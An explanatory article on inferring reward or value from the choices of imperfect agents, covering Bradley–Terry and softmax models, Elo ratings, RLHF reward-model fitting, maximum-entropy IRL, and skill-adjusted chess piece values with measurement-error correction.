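# Inferring reward or value from the choices of imperfect agents, and correcting for their skill

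## What is being inferred, and from what data

Researchers use people's choices and the results of their games to infer what the options are worth. Statisticians use game records to estimate the value of a chess piece or a playing card, and AI researchers use people's judgments to estimate the value of a chatbot's answer. People make mistakes, some more than others, so estimates that ignore those mistakes will get some of the values wrong. Several families of statistical methods are designed to correct for this. They rest on different assumptions about the mistakes, and researchers disagree about how much any method can correct.

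*Removing Skill Bias from Gaming Statistics* (Yang, 2018) gives an example of 100 games among three players, A, B and C. In each game, one of the two opponents made a certain move, and the side that made it won 60 times. This could reflect the quality of the move or the skill of the players who chose it, so the paper estimates how often the same players would have won anyway. In the record, A always beats B, C always beats A, and B and C split their games. C made the move most often, and B was most often the opponent who did not. If everyone who made the move is paired with everyone who did not, counting each player once per game, the first group should win 64% of the time based on the players' overall results alone. They won only 60%, so the move, if anything, made them less likely to win.

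Yang found a real case in more than 30,000 online games of *Through the Ages*, a civilisation-building board game. Good players favoured a card called Pyramids over the others in its set, yet those who played it won only about half the time against those who didn't. Players that good should have done better, so Yang concluded that the card is poor. The aim is to estimate how much making a move raises a player's chance of winning, with everything else the same. The plain win rate measures this only when all the players are equally skilled.

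### Results and choices

Game records are evidence of results. The rules define success, so nobody has to guess what the players were trying to achieve. In chess, this standard can even be applied to individual moves. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) uses tablebases, which are complete tables of the outcome under perfect play, for positions with six pieces or fewer. In these positions, a move is an error exactly when it gives up a forced win or a forced draw.

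Choices are a different kind of evidence, because the analyst has to interpret them to find the goal. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on language models. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answered Jacob Zuma, while another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. The rater (a person who judges or compares AI outputs) preferred the Ramaphosa answer, presumably because it was right. But that answer was also longer and more cautious. The comparison records only which answer the rater chose, not why, and there is no final score to grade the rater against.

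Some datasets contain both kinds of evidence. Chess programs often play their first moves from an "opening book", and *Comparing Typical Opening Move Choices Made by Humans and Chess Engines* lists the statistics that can go into one: the results of games with a given move, the move's popularity, the strength of the players who chose it, and how recently they played it. Popularity is evidence from choices, and an analyst would need the players' strength to answer Yang's question.

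### Reward, value and policy

Suppose a chess player near the end of a level game can choose between a safe move that secures a draw and a sharp move that wins if the player then finds a difficult follow-up, and loses otherwise. The reward measures how good an outcome or action is by the standard that the analyst wants to recover. In this example, it is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. The player's policy is the rule, possibly random, for picking an action in each situation.

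The value function gives the expected final result from a situation, and it depends on who plays on from there. Suppose a chess player can take a draw, worth 0.5, or play a sharp move that wins if they find the follow-up and loses otherwise. With a win worth 1 and a loss 0, the sharp move has an expected result of 0.9 for an expert who finds the follow-up nine times in ten, and 0.3 for a novice who finds it three times in ten. The reward is the same for both players, but the expert should play the sharp move and the novice should take the draw. A novice who learned from a database of expert games would copy the sharp move and do worse than by taking the draw.

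The two players differ in skill, meaning how reliably an agent picks the better option or gets the better result. The measure here is how often the player finds one particular move. The right measure depends on the kind of data, and much of the disagreement in this field is about which measure the data can support.

### Softmax choice and the Bradley–Terry model

To learn about value from the choices of people who err, an analyst needs a model of how they err. The usual one is softmax choice, also called Boltzmann rationality. The chance of choosing option a from a menu is

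P(a) = exp(β × v(a)) / Σ exp(β × v(b)),

where v is the value of an option and the sum runs over everything on the menu. The parameter β is the chooser's consistency. At β = 0 the choice is random, and at a very large β the chooser nearly always takes the best option.

With two options, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds of preferring one option to the other equal the difference in their scores. Each option's score is β times its value. Zermelo published the model in 1928 to rate chess players, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952 (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023, *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*).

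Suppose one answer is worth 1 more than another. At β = 0.5, the odds of choosing the better one are exp(0.5), or about 1.65 to 1, a 62% chance. At β = 2, they are exp(2), or about 7.4 to 1, an 88% chance. The odds depend only on β times the gap in value, so a gap of 4 at β = 0.5 also gives 88%. An analyst who sees only these choices cannot tell a careful person facing a small difference from a careless one facing a large difference.

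The formula can also be used to infer values from choices. Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that answer A is worth 1 more than answer B and that B is worth 1 more than A. A rater then picks A. If the rater's β is 2, the analyst should now be 88% confident that A is better, but if β is 0.5, the analyst should be only 62% confident. Four independent picks of A at β = 0.5 provide as much evidence as one pick at β = 2. An analyst who assumes too high a β will therefore be too confident in conclusions drawn from the rater's choices.

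One justification for the softmax formula comes from perception. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a popular class of models in which each option has a hidden value that a person perceives with some random error. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side), and the person picks the option that looks best, their choices follow the softmax formula. If the errors instead follow a normal distribution, the result is the Thurstone–Mosteller model, which Hamilton and colleagues note usually fits data about as well as softmax.

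The other answer comes from consistency conditions. Under the Bradley–Terry model, odds multiply, so if people prefer A to B at 2 to 1 and B to C at 3 to 1, they must prefer A to C at 6 to 1. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, assumes that better options are always more likely to be chosen and that the odds between any two options depend only on their value gap, regardless of what other options are available. With three or more options, softmax is the only rule that satisfies both assumptions. Raters usually compare just two options, and in that case any rule satisfies both if the better option's probability rises with the value gap.

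Pitis offers these conditions as advice for designing agents, but they can fail to describe people. The standard problem is near-duplicate options. If a rater is equally likely to choose a terse answer or a detailed one, and a close copy of the detailed answer is added, softmax gives each of the three a probability of one third. A real rater would more plausibly still choose the terse answer about half the time.

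### The Elo scale

The Elo system applies the same formula to chess players. The odds that one player beats another are 10 to the power of (rating difference / 400), so a 400-point gap means odds of 10 to 1 (Pav, 2025, *Inferring Piece Value in Chess and Chess Variants*), and a 200-point gap means about 3.2 to 1. In softmax terms, ratings are the values and β is about 0.0058 per point. Only rating differences affect the odds, and FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, calls its own scale arbitrary.

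Chess ratings come from game results. After each game, a player's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), where a draw counts as half a point. FIDE sets K at 40 for newcomers, 20 for most established players and 10 for those who have reached 2,400. When two players with equal ratings and a K of 20 meet, the winner gains 10 points.

The formula fits actual results fairly well but not exactly. At a 400-point gap, it gives the favourite an expected score of 0.91, and FIDE's official table, which follows a slightly different curve, gives 0.92. ChessBase's *The Elo rating system* reports that favourites scored 88.2% in 836 games with a gap of exactly 400 points.

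The two uses of the formula represent skill with different parameters. In the Elo system, each player's score represents their skill and is inferred from match results. When a rater compares two answers, the scores belong to the answers, and the rater's skill, if it is modeled at all, is β.

### Errors, confounders and selection

Random error can make an estimate too high or too low, and it shrinks with more data. For example, a lucky week can lift a chess player's rating above their true strength, and further games bring it back. Pav estimates that this kind of noise has a standard deviation of about 58 points in the difference between two players' ratings on Lichess, a free chess server.

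Systematic error has the same direction each time, so more data does not average it out. For example, the Elo formula ignores which player has the white pieces and therefore moves first. Berg's *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* compared the formula's predictions with about 2.1 million games between strong players and found that White outperformed them by the equivalent of some 35 rating points. With more games, we could only estimate that error more precisely. Correcting it requires including White's advantage in the formula.

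A confounder affects both the feature under study and the result, which makes their association misleading. If the feature is having an extra piece, skill is a confounder because, as Pav points out, a stronger player is less likely to fall behind and also makes better use of an advantage.

A selection effect arises when the recorded cases are not a fair sample of the cases of interest. Underdogs on Lichess win more often than the ratings predict. Pav suggests that some may choose stronger opponents because they know their own rating is too low. Random error in the ratings could produce the same pattern, and win rates alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

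### Where IRL and RLHF fit in

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from an agent's observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and searches for a policy that earns a lot of it. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, an early treatment, assumes that the behaviour is optimal and looks for reward functions that would make it so, of which there are usually many. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, relax the assumption of optimality by treating a demonstration as a softmax choice from everything the person could have done. Someone who walks a robot around a rug has therefore implicitly turned down every path across it. The analyst never observes the full set of options and may get it wrong. A comparison between two answers can be modelled in the same way, but the analyst can see both options.

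Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system to score well on a reward model, which scores responses and is fitted to human judgments. In the standard pipeline that Liu and colleagues describe, developers first train a language model to imitate answers that people wrote. Raters then compare pairs of the model's answers, and developers fit the scores that make the raters' picks most probable under the Bradley–Terry formula. Finally, developers train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behaviour, since it might otherwise exploit flaws in the reward model. Because the reward model is fitted to the raters' comparisons, errors in those comparisons carry over into this last stage. The standard formula has no term for the rater, so it gives a careless person's pick the same weight as a careful one's.

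### Five views

Researchers hold five main views on how far anyone can recover reward or value from such data:

- Errors average out, so a single noise model for everyone recovers the reward once there are enough judgments.
- Analysts can measure skill separately, for instance with Elo ratings, and adjust the results for it.
- Analysts can estimate each person's skill and the reward together, from the same choices.
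- People's mistakes follow patterns that random noise does not capture, so analysts must model the mistakes themselves, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues.
- Behaviour alone cannot settle what an agent wants, because different pairings of goals and mistakes lead to the same behaviour.

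## The view that errors average out

The usual way to fit a reward model treats all raters as one slightly unreliable person. Developers who do this may recognize that raters differ, but they assume that the raters' mistakes are unrelated to the answers, so that with enough judgments the mistakes cancel out and the differences in quality remain.

### The reward-model likelihood

The data are n comparisons. In comparison i, a rater read a prompt xᵢ and two answers, and preferred wᵢ (the winner) to lᵢ (the loser). Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of that choice is σ(r(xᵢ, wᵢ) − r(xᵢ, lᵢ)), where r is the reward and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) converts log-odds into a probability. Fitting the reward model means finding the r that maximises the average log-probability of the raters' choices:

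(1/n) Σ log σ(r(xᵢ, wᵢ) − r(xᵢ, lᵢ)).

This expression has no β because the fit measures reward in units that make everyone's β equal to 1. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) notes that the model assumes identical raters and equal noise in every comparison.

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features of the prompt and answer, r = η·φ(x, y). The difference in reward between answers w and l is then η·(φ(x, w) − φ(x, l)), so, as Liu and colleagues point out, estimating the weights η is logistic regression on feature differences. For example, if a feature is 1 when the answer is factually right and 0 when it is wrong, and raters pick the right answer in 80% of the pairs that differ only in this feature, the best-fitting weight is log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. Anything that adds equally to both answers' rewards cancels in the subtraction,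 so comparisons can show that one answer is better than another but not whether either is good.

The features allow errors to average out. Raters seldom judge the same pair twice, and Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, note that N answers often get only N/2 comparisons, far too few to score each answer separately. But thousands of those pairs may differ in accuracy, and all of them help determine the weight on accuracy, so a careless click on one pair matters very little. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural-network version of this regression converges to the true reward, up to an added constant, as comparisons accumulate. The proof assumes that the Bradley–Terry model is right and that the reward varies smoothly with the features.

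### Why developers use one model for everyone

One reason to assume that errors average out is that the assumption has worked with little data and untrained people. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues gave contractors a one- or two-sentence description of a task and asked them to compare one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game. The contractors took three to five seconds per judgment. Between 15 minutes and five hours of this feedback was enough for the system to learn most of the tasks.

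Christiano and colleagues made one change to the softmax formula: they assumed a 10% chance, the same for every contractor, of answering at random. Under plain softmax, a contractor comparing two clips whose scores differ by 6 should pick the worse one only 0.25% of the time, so a single mistake on an obvious pair would pull the fitted scores sharply together. With the change, the figure is about 5%, and a mistake distorts the scores less.

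A more theoretical defence relies on differences between raters. In Sun and colleagues' account, each rater has fixed biases for and against particular answers and always picks the one that looks better to them. The randomness comes from drawing a rater from the population. If one rater overvalues jokes and another undervalues them, their biases look like noise once a developer pools their judgments. The choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly if the difference in bias between two answers has the same logistic distribution for every prompt and every pair of answers.

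Sun and colleagues also argue that the reward model doesn't need to get the probabilities right. A developer who generates several answers to a prompt and keeps the highest-scoring one needs only the correct order, and any increasing function of the true reward gives the same order. Raters therefore only have to be right at least half the time, and more often when the gap in value is larger.

### Maximum-entropy IRL

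The same approach to errors appears in inverse reinforcement learning, where the data are whole sequences of actions. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) wanted to learn what taxi drivers care about from their routes. They described each route ζ by feature counts f(ζ), such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and assumed that its reward is a weighted sum θ·f(ζ).

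Their method starts by requiring the model's average feature counts to match the drivers'. If the drivers average 0.25 hard left turns per trip, so must the model. Many probability distributions over routes satisfy this, and most of them favour some routes for reasons that the features don't supply. Ziebart and colleagues therefore choose the distribution with the highest entropy, meaning the one that spreads probability as evenly as the constraints allow. In symbols, they maximise −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ) subject to

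Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) = f̃ and Σ P(ζ) = 1,

where f̃ is the drivers' average. To solve this, attach a multiplier to each constraint: θ for the feature counts and μ for the total probability. Setting the derivative with respect to P(ζ) to zero gives

−log P(ζ) − 1 + θ·f(ζ) + μ = 0, and so P(ζ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is softmax choice over entire routes, with β absorbed into θ. The multipliers that enforce the matching turn out to be the reward weights, as Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain.

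The algorithm finds the weights by repeatedly comparing the drivers' average counts with the model's. If the drivers use more motorway than the model predicts, the algorithm raises the weight on motorway. If there are only two routes, identical except that one has a hard left turn, and drivers take that route on a quarter of trips, the weight on the turn settles at log(0.25/0.75), or about −1.10, which is the same number a Bradley–Terry fit would give.

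The derivation assumes that each action has a predictable result. When results are uncertain, Gleave and Toyer recommend maximising *causal* entropy, which counts only the randomness in the agent's choices. Ordinary entropy also counts randomness in the outcomes, so maximising it would build in a preference for actions with uncertain results.

Ziebart and colleagues pooled more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh cab drivers and fitted a single set of weights. On 7,403 trips held out for testing, the model's most likely route shared 79% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72% for a model that predicted the fastest route. This is good evidence that the method predicts what drivers do, but weaker evidence about what they want, because capturing drivers' habitual mistakes also improves prediction. Because the method matches averages, a policy that follows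 the fitted model does only about as well as the average driver in the pool.

### Many kinds of feedback as softmax choices

Jeon and colleagues treat a demonstration as a choice from everything the person could have done, and they interpret many other kinds of feedback as choices too. An analyst needs to specify the options the person had and what each option implies for the robot's behaviour.

When someone pushes a robot arm away from a vase, their options are all the pushes they could have given, and each push implies a smoothly bent version of the arm's planned path. When someone switches a robot off, their options are to press the button, which implies that the robot stops where it is, or to do nothing, which implies that it carries on. If they press it, the robot can infer that stopping probably had the higher reward. A row of shoes lined up by the door is also evidence about reward,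 since somebody chose to put them there.

Each observation then has a softmax probability under any proposed reward, and the analyst can combine the observations with Bayes' rule. In *An Optimization-Centric Theory of Mind for Human-Robot Interaction*, Dragan presents demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and stop commands as versions of the same formula.

Jeon and colleagues add a justification that resembles the taxi derivation. Suppose an analyst knows only that a person's choices fall short of the best available reward by ε on average. Softmax is the highest-entropy distribution that fits this, with a lower β for a larger ε. The argument supports softmax as a default when the analyst knows nothing else about the errors. It doesn't justify using the same β for everyone, or for both a panicked press of an off switch and a considered comparison. Dragan calls β a "hacky hyperparameter"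 and proposes inferring it together with the reward.

### When pooling is safe

Suppose raters vary widely in how careful they are, but each is more likely to be right than wrong on every pair. If developers assign them to pairs at random, the better option will win the majority of a large enough sample. Majorities in small samples are unreliable. Five independent raters who are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority 68% of the time, while 101 such raters do so about 98% of the time. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, accepts this kind of reasoning as a possible defence of majority labels on matters of fact.

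Zhang and Chen (2025), in *Model-free Rank Aggregation in the Presence of Rater Heterogeneity*, extend the result to full rankings without assuming the Bradley–Terry model. They choose the ranking that agrees with the most comparisons. Every rater is more likely to be right than wrong about any two options they compare, so the true ranking has the highest expected agreement. With enough comparisons spread across the pairs, the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order goes to zero, however much the raters differ.

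Real data partly support this view. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) studied a dataset in which two crowd workers and two screened experts judged each comparison between six language models. On the 2,885 comparisons where the two crowd workers agreed with each other and the two experts did too, the experts and the crowd chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Yet the two groups' judgments ranked the six models identically.

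This was partly luck, since at least one model changed place 28% of the time when Jha resampled the comparisons, and the estimated chance was 86% for ten models spread over the same range. Reward models also learn from individual comparisons rather than from a ranking of six averages. Jha suspects that they inherit the disagreement but did not test this. The regression pools comparisons through their shared features, so I don't expect all of the 9.2% to carry over.

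### What pooling does to the spacing

Pooling raters' choices can preserve the order of the options' values while distorting the sizes of the gaps between them. Suppose half the raters have β = 2 and half have β = 0.5, and developers randomly assign raters to pairs of options to compare.

| True gap in value | Correct at β = 2 | Correct at β = 0.5 | Correct overall | Pooled log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
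| 1 | 88.1% | 62.2% | 75.2% | 1.11 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 81.8% | 90.8% | 2.28 |

The pooled log-odds rank the two gaps correctly, but their ratio is about 2:1 (2.28 to 1.11), while the true gaps are in the ratio 3:1. At a gap of 3, the careful raters almost never err, so nearly all the remaining errors come from the careless raters, and their low β determines how fast the log-odds grow. More data from the same raters would make the two log-odds estimates more precise but would not correct their ratio.

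The distortion also depends on which pairs developers collect. For example, if four answers are worth 0, 1, 2 and 3 and raters compare only neighbours, the fitted scores are evenly spaced, as they should be, at 1.11 apart. If raters compare the best answer directly with the worst, the fitted gap between those two is 2.28 instead of 3.32, so no single set of Bradley–Terry scores fits both kinds of comparison.

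None of this matters when choosing the best of several answers to one prompt, but it does in training, where the same change to a model can improve some answers and worsen others. Suppose a change improves two answers by 3 each and worsens five others by 1 each. The true total is 6 − 5, a gain of 1. With the pooled scores, it is about 4.6 − 5.5, a loss of roughly 1, so training would reject a change that it should accept. The penalty for departing from the earlier model has a similar effect, since training must weigh the size of a gain in reward against the size of the change.

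Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, found such trade-offs in a training run that used direct preference optimisation, a method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Overall performance on the training objective improved, but 27% of the examples they tracked ended up worse than at the start. They also prove that no algorithm using only records of which answer people preferred can always select the best model. Bradley–Terry estimates how much better one answer is from how often people choose it. But nearly everyone will prefer the corrected answer whether the correction fixes a spelling mistake or bad medical advice, so the formula would score the two improvements alike even if every rater were equally careful.

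Their remedy is to ask raters how much they would pay for the better answer. They collected more than 25,000 such judgments from five raters, and a model trained on the amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on choices alone. This suggests that choices leave out information that raters can provide, although the test favours the model trained on amounts and the payments were hypothetical.

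### Two conditions

Even the claim about order depends on two conditions.

Raters' errors average out only if they are unrelated to the content of the answers. Suppose length has no value, but raters generally favor longer answers, by 0.4 in log-odds per extra 100 words. The regression will give length a weight of 0.4, and more comparisons will only make that estimate more precise. If one answer is better by 0.3 (with β = 1) but 100 words shorter, raters will choose it only 47.5% of the time, so the majority will be wrong. A diverse group of raters helps only if their biases point in different directions.

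The raters' skill must also be unrelated to the items they judge. Suppose answer A is worth 2 more than a reference answer, and answer B is worth 1 more. If raters with β = 0.5 compare A with the reference and raters with β = 2 compare B with it, the log-odds of choosing the answer over the reference are 1 for A and 2 for B, so the fitted model ranks B first. Random assignment prevents this by giving every pair the same expected mix of raters.

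## The view that results can be adjusted for measured skill

Developers can assign raters to answers at random, but chess players reach their positions through their own play. The player who is a knight ahead is usually the stronger one, and would have won more than half the time without the extra knight. An analyst with a separate measure of skill can try to remove the effect of skill from the results. Chess suits this approach because online games include both players' ratings.

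Pav used those ratings to estimate what each piece is worth. Players traditionally count a knight or a bishop as three pawns, a rook as five and a queen as nine. Pav instead measured the pieces in rating points, so a knight's value is the increase in a player's rating that would help as much as an extra knight.

### How skill gets into the record

Skill is a confounder here because stronger players lose fewer pieces and also make better use of the ones they have. Pav wants to know the effect of being a knight up, apart from skill. Comparing everyone who is a knight up with everyone who isn't would mix the two effects. Comparing games with the same gap in skill separates them, as long as nothing else affects both the position and the result.

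Nobody can observe skill directly, so the rating is used as a proxy. Lichess uses Glicko-2, which has the same scale as Elo. A rating summarises a player's earlier games, so it doesn't reflect whether the player is tired today. A tired player is more likely to lose a knight by mistake and to play the rest of the game badly. Adjusting for ratings doesn't remove this confounding, which would make the knight look more valuable than it is.

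### The regression

Pav fits a logistic regression to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = w + b(s₁ − s₂) + v_P ΔP + v_N ΔN + v_B ΔB + v_R ΔR + v_Q ΔQ.

Here p is White's chance of winning, w is the advantage of moving first, and s₁ − s₂ is White's rating minus Black's. ΔN is White's number of knights minus Black's, and the other Δ terms are the same differences for pawns, bishops, rooks and queens. The full version has a small extra term for whose turn it is, and a draw counts as half a win and half a loss. This is the Bradley–Terry model again, except that each side's score includes its pieces as well as its rating.

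Dividing a coefficient by ln(10)/400, or about 0.0058, converts it into rating points. An extra pawn, for example, adds about 0.39 to the log-odds, which is 67.6 points. On the same scale, the skill coefficient b should be 1.

Pav used Lichess games from 2013 and 2014 that ended normally and gave each player at least five minutes. Both players had to have a rating of at least 1,200 and at least 50 games in the previous six months. That left 4,106,242 games. Pav then dropped very short games, very long ones and a few with unusual material, and took a snapshot of each remaining game at a random moment.

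A snapshot can fall in the middle of a trade. If White has just taken a knight and Black is about to take back, White is a knight ahead for one turn, and the lead is worth nothing. Pav therefore dropped every snapshot in which the next move was a capture, leaving 3,008,797. The filter is crude because it also drops positions where a player is about to win a piece for good, and winning pieces is one of the main ways players turn an advantage into a win.

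### Why noisy ratings shrink the skill coefficient

Pav first regressed results on the rating gap alone, without including any pieces. If ratings measured skill exactly and the Elo formula were right, the coefficient b would be 1. The estimate was 0.853.

This is attenuation. A player whose rating is 200 points above the opponent's is, on average, less than 200 points better, because luck accounts for some of the lead. In a linear regression with one explanatory variable, independent noise multiplies the coefficient by

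variance of the true values / (variance of the true values + variance of the noise).

Suppose true gaps in skill have a standard deviation of 140 points, and the ratings add noise with a standard deviation of 58. The factor is then 140² / (140² + 58²), or about 0.85, and a published lead of 200 points reflects a true lead of about 171. The formula is only approximate for a logistic regression.

The same noise can also distort the piece values, which are what Pav set out to measure. If the rating captures only part of a player's skill, the regression will attribute some of the rest to material, because stronger players tend to be ahead in material. We would therefore expect uncorrected piece values to be too high. *Scalar-on-function regression with measurement error in the functional regressors* (2026) simulates the effect of measurement error because the exact effect is hard to derive with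 several explanatory variables.

### Simulation-extrapolation

Simulation-extrapolation, or SIMEX, corrects for noise in a rating by adding more, because the analyst can't remove the noise already there. *Measurement Error in Nutritional Epidemiology* (2020) sets out the steps. The analyst adds random noise of a known size to the noisy variable and refits the regression, then repeats this with different amounts of noise. The analyst then fits a curve to the way the coefficient changes and extends it back to zero noise. Knowing how far to extend the curve requires knowing how much noise the data originally contained.

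In the example above, the approximate formula gives these coefficients:

| Variance of the noise | Skill coefficient | 1 / coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 58² (published ratings) | 0.85 | 1.17 |
| 2 × 58² | 0.74 | 1.34 |
| 3 × 58² | 0.66 | 1.51 |

The last column rises by 0.17 at each step, so going back one step from the published ratings gives a corrected coefficient of 1.17 − 0.17 = 1.

The estimate at zero noise depends on the shape of the curve. A straight line through the first two coefficients, 0.85 and 0.74, would give only 0.96. Statisticians know the right curve for simple linear regression, but *Methods to address measurement error in both Outcome and Covariates* (2026) warns that they would probably have to estimate it in most other settings. Pav started from the reciprocal rule in the table and found that adding higher powers of the noise variance improved the fit.

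The piece values need a different curve. Pav derives the approximation

estimated value = true value − k × σ² × b,

where σ² is the variance of the noise, b is the skill coefficient estimated at that level of noise, and k is a constant, which is negative if stronger players tend to be ahead in material. If we plot the estimated value of a knight against σ² × b, the points should lie on a straight line that reaches the true value at σ² = 0.

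To find out how much noise Lichess ratings contain, Pav used the Elo formula to simulate games between players of known skill, and recorded how the skill coefficient fell as the simulated ratings got noisier. Pav then added noise to the real ratings. The coefficient fell in the same way as in the simulation if the gap between two real ratings was assumed to already contain noise with a standard deviation of about 58 points.

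This estimate assumes that the Elo formula would fit perfectly if we knew everyone's true skill. If underdogs do better than expected partly because underrated players seek out stronger opponents, the noise is not independent of the gap and 58 is the wrong correction. Pav makes one independent check, calculating how much a rating should fluctuate given the size of its updates. K, which sets the size of those updates, was about 23 for a typical Lichess game in the sample. For two equal players, Pav's formula then gives noise of 64 points if they never draw and 61 if they draw one game in ten, both reassuringly close to 58. But the main method gave 34 points for Chess 960 (which shuffles the starting position) and 67 for Antichess (where the aim is to lose all your pieces), and Pav can't explain why they differ so much.

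Pav also tested the whole correction on synthetic data, using rating gaps from real games and an invented difference in knights that tended to favour the stronger player. The true coefficients were 1 for skill, 15 points for moving first and 45 points for a knight. From ratings with 58 points of noise, the method recovered 0.994, 15.1 and 45.1. The extrapolation works when its assumptions hold, but the test could not show that they hold on Lichess, since Pav built the data to satisfy them.

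### The piece values

The table gives the results in rating points, except for the skill coefficient.

| | Noise correction only | Capture filter only | Both | Both, in pawns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill coefficient | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.94 | |
| Pawn | 60.1 | 69.3 | 67.6 | 1 |
| Knight | 147 | 197 | 195 | 2.9 |
| Bishop | 168 | 218 | 214 | 3.2 |
| Rook | 248 | 314 | 311 | 4.6 |
| Queen | 479 | 652 | 650 | 9.6 |

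Measured in pawns, the piece values are close to the traditional ones. The noise correction raised the skill coefficient from 0.80 to 0.94 but lowered the piece values by less than 3%. The capture filter raised them by 12% to 36%. Extending the filter to positions with a capture one ply (one player's turn) later made little further difference.

The elaborate part of the method hardly affected the answer to Pav's question, but a simple choice about which positions to count affected it a lot. The usual measure of uncertainty doesn't reflect that choice. Pav resampled the games and got a 95% interval of 645 to 653 points for the queen, yet without the capture filter the estimate is 479. With three million games, random error is negligible, and nearly all the remaining risk is of systematic error.

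The results put skill and material on the same scale. Suppose a player has an extra knight but faces an opponent rated 200 points higher. The knight is worth 195 points and the skill gap subtracts 0.94 × 200 = 188, so the player is 7 points better off and should score about 51%. Without the knight, the figure would be 25%. This treats the 200 points as a true gap in skill. If it is a gap in published ratings, which overstate true gaps on average, the uncorrected coefficients give a better forecast. With them, the player is 197 − 0.80 × 200 = 37 points better off and should score 55%, which is still close to even.

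This prediction is for a random moment in the game. Between plies 10 and 19, a knight is worth 97 points and the skill gap counts in full, so the same player should score about 35%. Between plies 90 and 99, a knight is worth 262 points and the skill coefficient has fallen to 0.54, which gives 71%. Pav's explanation is that many late positions are nearly decided, so the difference in skill has less effect. This would also explain why the skill coefficient in the table stays below 1 after the noise correction.

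In antichess, the same regression gives a pawn a value of −49 points and a queen −67, so the method isn't just reproducing what chess players believe about pieces.

### What a rating leaves out

*Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (Park, 2026) adjusts for ratings without using the Elo formula. It estimates the expected score directly from Lichess games, based on the rating gap, the players' level and the time limit. For example, at equal ratings, White scores 51.5% in blitz (fast chess) but 50.5% in slow games.

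Park compared results from 1,661 opening positions that Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, evaluates as level with the results predicted by the players' ratings. The typical position favoured one side by about two percentage points. To check that this wasn't noise, Park divided the accounts into two groups, kept only games between accounts in the same group, and measured each position's advantage separately in each group. After subtracting the average for each family of openings, an advantage of one point in the first group predicted an advantage of 0.69 points in the second.

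That slope of 0.69 is attenuated because the leans in the first group are noisy estimates. Park calculated that about 65.5% of their variation was real. Dividing 0.69 by 0.655 gives a corrected slope of about 1.05, so the leans seem to carry over fully. This correction is much simpler than SIMEX, but it requires measuring the same thing twice.

A real difference between the sides therefore remained after adjusting for ratings, and Park can't tell what causes it. One side of the position may be harder to play, or the players who choose that side may have studied it and may play it better than their ratings suggest. According to Park, no analysis of games that people chose to play can rule out the second explanation, so Park plans to run an experiment that assigns players to sides at random.

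### Taking the pieces away

Pav ran something close to such an experiment for pieces. Two copies of Stockfish played from the normal opening position, except that one side was missing a piece or two. Skill can't affect who starts ahead in these games because the experimenter decides it. Pav ran 461,000 games, including some with no pieces removed, at four strength settings, and adjusted for the settings.

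| | Self-play, pieces removed | Human games, plies 10–19 | Human games, random moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn | 93 | 23 | 68 |
| Knight | 250 | 97 | 195 |
| Bishop | 274 | 112 | 214 |
| Rook | 333 | 174 | 311 |
| Queen | 460 | 379 | 650 |
| Queen, in pawns | 4.9 | 16.6 | 9.6 |

The results differ even early in the game, when the two kinds of data should be most alike: every piece is worth less in the human data than in self-play. The gap is largest for the pawn, which is worth four times as much in self-play, and smallest for the queen. (The early human figure is for ordinary pawns, because that regression has separate terms for pawns that no enemy pawn can stop.) As a result, a queen is worth 4.9 pawns in self-play, compared with 9.6 in the human data as a whole.

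Pav offers three possible reasons for the higher self-play values. The human snapshots may still include unfinished trades, some other selection effect may make early leads less decisive, or Stockfish may be better at using a lead. Pav does not explain the queen's low value in pawns.

Unfinished trades can't explain the gap between the human data and the self-play result. They reduce the queen's estimated value by a larger share than the pawn's, so filtering them out widens the gap. In the human data, a queen is worth 8.0 pawns without the capture filter and 9.6 pawns with it.

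Stockfish's skill alone may not explain why the pawn is worth so much in self-play. A single pawn can decide a game between players who rarely err, while almost anyone can win with an extra queen, but strong engines still produce the traditional ratios when pieces are captured in normal play. *Finding the value of pieces* ran a similar regression on 100,000 positions from games between strong engines and got 9.8 pawns for the queen. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) got 9.5 from games that AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, played against itself.

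Removing pieces seems to affect their estimated values more than who is playing does. In *PAWN*, Tang, Davulcu and colleagues (2026) deleted one piece at a time from positions in grandmaster games and measured how much Stockfish's evaluation changed. By this measure a queen is worth 5.1 pawns and a rook 3.8, much as in Pav's self-play. They suggest that Stockfish's evaluation reflects the chances of winning, drawing and losing. A side that has lost a knight for nothing is probably losing already, so further losses make less and less difference.

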